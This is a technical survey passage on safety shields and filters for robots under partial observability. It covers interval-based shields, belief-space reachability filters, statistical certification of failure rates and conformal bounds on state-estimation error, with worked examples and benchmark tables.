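Their worked example has two states that never change. At first, the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The machine then receives a reading that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible posterior for state 1 is

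$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} = \frac{7}{13} \approx 0.538$$

and the highest is 27/31 ≈ 0.871. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield can guarantee a probability of 0.538 that it is safe. With a required probability of 0.6, it blocks the action.

To decide which actions are safe in which states, the method uses an ordinary shield for a machine that can see its state. In each state, that shield lists the actions that keep the machine in a safe set with probability at least $\gamma$. The interval shield permits an action only if, for every belief in its set, the probability that the action is on the list is at least $\beta$. If the machine starts in the safe set and always has a permitted action, then

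$$P_{\text{data}}\Big(P(\text{safe for } H \text{ steps}) \ge (\beta\gamma)^H\Big) \ge \lambda$$

The outer probability concerns the labelled data, and $\lambda$ is the confidence that all the intervals are correct. The inner probability concerns the run, and is at least 0.358 with $\beta = 0.95$, $\gamma = 1$ and 20 steps. This bound must fall as the number of steps grows because small risks accumulate.

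The proof multiplies the per-step bounds. This is valid as long as no action counts as safe once the machine has left the safe set, because failed states then count against every action.

The intervals cover the error that comes from having few samples. They don't cover changes in the sensor after the tests, unless its new error rates stay inside them. If the engineers tested the alarm in a clean laboratory and dust later raises its miss rate to 40%, neither of the rover's intervals is wide enough to include that rate.

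### Four case studies

Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields on four problems. In TaxiNet, an aircraft uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway, and the model has 16 states and 16 readings. In Obstacle, a robot crosses a grid, and the model has 50 states but only three readings. In CartPole, a cart balances a pole, and the model has 82 states and 82 readings. Refuel has 344 states and 29 readings, and the robot cannot directly observe whether it has crashed or run out of fuel. The states in TaxiNet and CartPole are ranges of continuous positions and speeds, so the guarantee applies to the simplified models, but the shields don't round the beliefs over those states.

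A run can end safely, fail, or get stuck because the shield blocks every action. The table shows the percentages of 200 runs that failed, got stuck and ended safely, in that order. For each shield with an adjustable threshold, Scarbro and Mangal chose the value with the fewest failures.

| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval shield | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | too slow | too slow |
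| Sample of beliefs from the intervals | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Single belief from estimated error rates | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 84 / 16 |
| Latest reading only | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 97.5 / 2.5 |
| Belief support | 9 / 91 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | too large |

The results for belief supports show that ignoring probabilities can make a shield too restrictive. In TaxiNet, the camera confuses so many positions that no support is winning, and the shield blocks nearly every run. In CartPole, a single reading almost identifies the state, so all the shields that were fast enough to run did equally well.

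The interval shield failed less often than the single belief in TaxiNet and Obstacle, but in Obstacle it also got stuck much more often. Its advantage in TaxiNet was small when Scarbro and Mangal chose the sensor's error rates to cause as many failures as possible. Across the interval widths they tried, its lowest failure rate was 27.0%, compared with 29.5% for the single belief. At that width it got stuck in 19.5% of runs, compared with 0.5% for the single belief. A designer who can collect plenty of labelled data may therefore gain little from the intervals, which also take at least a hundred times as long to compute.

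The formal bound was correct but loose. With $\beta = 0.95$, it guaranteed that at least 35.8% of TaxiNet runs would avoid failure, and 66% did. The failure rate was lower with $\beta = 0.90$, at 25.5% compared with 34%, even though the shield was less strict. Chance may explain part of this. Another possible reason is that the machine takes a random permitted action when the shield blocks one, so a stricter shield replaces more of the trained controller's choices with random ones.

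### Data that more samples cannot correct

More labelled data narrows an interval, but not always around the right value. In the example of drivers who can see ice when the machine can't, suppose that the road is icy with probability 0.2, and that a car which accelerates skids half the time on ice and never on a dry road. Human drivers accelerate 10% of the time on ice and 90% of the time when it is dry. Among the recorded accelerations, the share with a skid is

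$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9} \approx 0.0135$$

A machine that can't see ice and accelerates anyway would skid with probability 0.1, more than seven times the estimate of 0.0135 from the records. A million more records would give a very narrow interval around 0.0135.

Jing and Nakahira correct for this with causal reinforcement learning, which uses additional information to separate the effect of an action from the reasons drivers chose it. They use the corrected data to estimate the probability of staying safe until the end of the run, and restrict the machine to actions that keep this probability above a limit. They prove that such an action always exists if the probability starts above the limit, which avoids the dead ends of one-step filters. The result depends on having the right additional information, such as a measured variable that reflects the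 hidden one.

### A game over positions and beliefs

Interaction with people adds another source of error, because a person's intentions can be hidden and a person can act in misleading ways. Control engineers often handle unpredictable opponents with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which treats safety as a game. Let $g(x)$ be the safety margin in state $x$, negative after a collision. The robot chooses $u$ to keep the margin high, and the opponent chooses $d$ to make it low. The value of the game satisfies

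$$V(x) = \min\Big\{ g(x),\ \max_u \min_d V\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \Big\}$$

where $f$ gives the next state. $V(x)$ is the lowest margin that will ever occur if both sides play as well as possible. The states with $V(x) \ge 0$ form the largest set in which the robot can stay safe against every opponent. This set is controlled-invariant, because from each of its states the maximising control keeps the value non-negative.

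Planning for the worst opponent can be far too cautious. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) gives a driving example in which a car meets a person who may be walking or riding a Segway. A pedestrian can move at up to 2 m/s in either direction, and a Segway rider at up to 8 m/s in one direction. If the car never tries to find out which it has met, it has to allow for both throughout the encounter.

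In 2023, Hu and co-authors proposed a belief-space safety filter, which plays the same game over a combined state $z = (x, b)$. Here $b$ is the robot's belief about the person's type, meaning the kind of traveller and the destination. The recursion becomes

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{ g(x),\ \max_u \min_{d \in \hat D(z)} V\big(F(z,u,d)\big) \Big\}$$

$F$ updates both the physical state and the belief. The set $\hat D(z)$ contains every action possible for at least one type whose believed probability is above a threshold. In Hu's example, the threshold for the kind of traveller is 0.2. Once the probability of "Segway" falls below it, the filter ignores actions that only a Segway rider could take. Because $F$ includes the belief update, the calculation also accounts for what the car will learn later. The car can approach a little closer now if the person's next movements will reveal their type in time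 for it to brake.

Because of the threshold, the filter treats a 19% chance of a Segway as zero and a 21% chance as a full possibility. Its guarantee requires the person's actual action to be in $\hat D(z)$ at every step, a condition Hu calls the Inference Hypothesis. Even a perfectly calibrated belief can violate this condition, because a type with a 19% probability will sometimes be the true one.

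The physical state and the beliefs together have 18 dimensions, but Hu puts the practical limit for grid calculations at seven, so a neural network approximates $V$ instead. The network is trained by reinforcement learning against an opponent that tries to cause collisions. The opponent learned to move in ways that kept the car's belief close to uniform. The filter has to guard against both kinds of traveller as long as their probabilities stay above the threshold, so the car loses time and space because of the deception.

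In 1,000 simulated encounters with such an opponent, the car stayed safe in 94.3% and completed its task in 99.8%. With a filter that ignored beliefs and prepared for every opponent action, it stayed safe in 77.7% and completed its task in 37.6%. In theory, the filter that ignored beliefs should be safer. Its low safety rate suggests errors in its neural network, or starting positions from which no control was safe against every action.

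### Testing where inference is reliable

The learned filter needs a guarantee that doesn't assume a perfect network or perfect inference. Hu uses a statistical test that Lin and Bansal developed for filters without beliefs. The designer draws $N$ independent starting points from the region where $V(z) \ge \delta$, simulates a complete run from each, and counts the $k$ runs that become unsafe at any time. If

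$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i} \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta$$

then the designer can be confident at level $1 - \beta$ that a new run fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures if the true failure rate were $\varepsilon$. Hu derives the condition from conformal prediction, and it is the same as the classical binomial test.

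With no failures, the condition is $(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \beta$. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.001$, this requires at least 135 runs. If one run fails, the designer needs 181 in total. These numbers don't depend on how many dimensions the belief has or how the filter works. The guarantee covers the whole mission, since a run counts as a failure if the car is unsafe at any moment.

Hu ran the test with 20,000 simulated encounters of ten seconds each, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 10^{-5}$. There were 438 failures, which certifies a safety rate of 97.34%. In 475 of the encounters, the opponent at some point took an action outside $\hat D(z)$, and 338 of those became unsafe. The other 19,525 encounters had 100 failures, so most of the failures came from wrong inference.

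Certifying a higher rate usually means raising $\delta$, which shrinks the permitted region everywhere, including where the car's inference is good. With $\delta = 0.7$, the certified rate was 98.7%. Hu instead trained a classifier on a million simulated starting points to predict whether inference would hold for the whole run. Of 200,000 test points, it rejected 4.67% and misjudged 0.92%. Samples for certification are then drawn only from the points the classifier accepts, which form the trusted inference region. With $\delta$ back at 0.1, 107 of 20,000 runs failed, and the certified rate rose to 99.21%. Inference was wrong in 101 of the 107 failures.

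A wrong classifier can't invalidate this result, because the test measures failures in whatever region the classifier selects. A poor one would only lower the certified rate or shrink the region. The guarantee doesn't cover the starting points that the classifier rejects. From those points, the car has to return control to the driver or switch to a more cautious filter, and the safety of the whole system depends on how well that fallback works.

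If the test doesn't reach the desired confidence, Hu suggests running it again with a higher $\delta$ or more samples. Each extra attempt is another chance to pass by luck, so the designer should add up the error probabilities. With $\beta = 10^{-5}$, the total for ten attempts is only 0.0001.

More seriously, the test covers only one distribution of starting points and one opponent. Hu argues that less aggressive people will usually cause fewer failures than the trained adversary. This is plausible, but an ordinary pedestrian who behaves in a way the simulation never included could still mislead the car. The certified rate is also an average over starting points, so some may be much more dangerous than others.

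### Bounding the estimation error

In *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, Jahanshahi and Chen (2026) use data at an earlier stage to measure how wrong the robot's state estimate can be, then design a filter that tolerates errors of that size. The filter uses a single state estimate and a bound on its error instead of a full belief.

For each of $M$ practice runs, the designer records the largest distance between the true and estimated states at any sampling time. Conformal prediction uses these $M$ distances to compute a radius that bounds this largest error in a new run with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The method adds a margin for error growth between sampling times and enlarges every obstacle by the total. It then solves a Hamilton–Jacobi game in which the robot moves according to its estimate and the opponent represents the remaining errors.

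A control barrier-value function is a version of $V$ that multiplies later margins by a growing positive factor. The factor doesn't change the sign of the value, so the safe set stays the same, but the function satisfies a barrier condition that a quadratic program can check while the robot runs. The game includes the control limits, so the program has a solution for every estimate in the safe set where the function is smooth. For the Gaussian and particle belief filters, the existence of a solution was an assumption. If the robot starts in the safe set and the assumptions hold, its true state stays safe for the whole run with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

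In the example, a robot moves in a plane among circular obstacles and measures only its position. From 500 practice runs with $\alpha = 0.05$, the designer takes the 476th smallest of the recorded errors, which is 0.0742. Jahanshahi and Chen show one run, in which the robot passes safely between two obstacles. They report a safety rate above 95% but don't give the exact figure.

The guarantee covers only disturbances like those in the practice runs, which varied at random. The robot's estimator never uses measurements to correct its velocity estimate, so a steady push of 0.1, which is within the stated limit, would take the velocity error past 0.0742 in less than a second. The allowance for error growth between samples assumes that the error changes by at most 0.0146 per second, which is false in this example because the same push changes it by 0.1 per second. This makes little difference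 over the sampling interval of 0.02 seconds.

The practice runs also require the true state, which an engineer might get from a motion-capture system in a laboratory. The runs must use the final filter, because the controls it selects can affect the estimation errors. But the filter depends on the radius being calibrated, so Jahanshahi and Chen repeat the calibration until the radius settles. In their example, the controls cancel out of the estimation error, so repeating the calibration doesn't change the radius.

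The two methods have different requirements. Jahanshahi and Chen need a mathematical model of the estimator and a grid over the estimated state, which has four dimensions in their example. Hu needs neither for the test, but has to simulate the complete system and the people it will meet. Their enlarged obstacles also treat all errors within the radius alike, so the robot can't benefit from what it will learn later in the run.

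### Filters on learned states

Some robots use camera images directly and have no set of physical states over which to form a belief. Hu cites recent filters that apply reachability to a latent state, which is a neural network's numerical summary of what the robot has seen. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy proposed one such filter in 2025. A learned world model predicts how each action will change the latent state, and the filter uses those predictions in the safety game.

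A latent state can include dangers that are hard to describe with positions and speeds, but it lacks the properties that make beliefs useful for safety. Its entries can't be summed to get the probability of being unsafe, and its updates can't be checked against Bayes' rule. Like a finite-state controller, it may also leave out relevant information.

Hu suggests that tests like the one for belief-space filters could also lead to guarantees for latent-space filters. The binomial test needs only independent runs and a reliable record of which ones failed, so it doesn't matter what the filter's numbers mean. The runs should not all come from the learned world model, because a danger missing from the model would also be missing from the test. With 99.9% confidence, 135 real runs without a failure again support a 5% limit on the failure probability, and a 0.1% limit requires 6,905.
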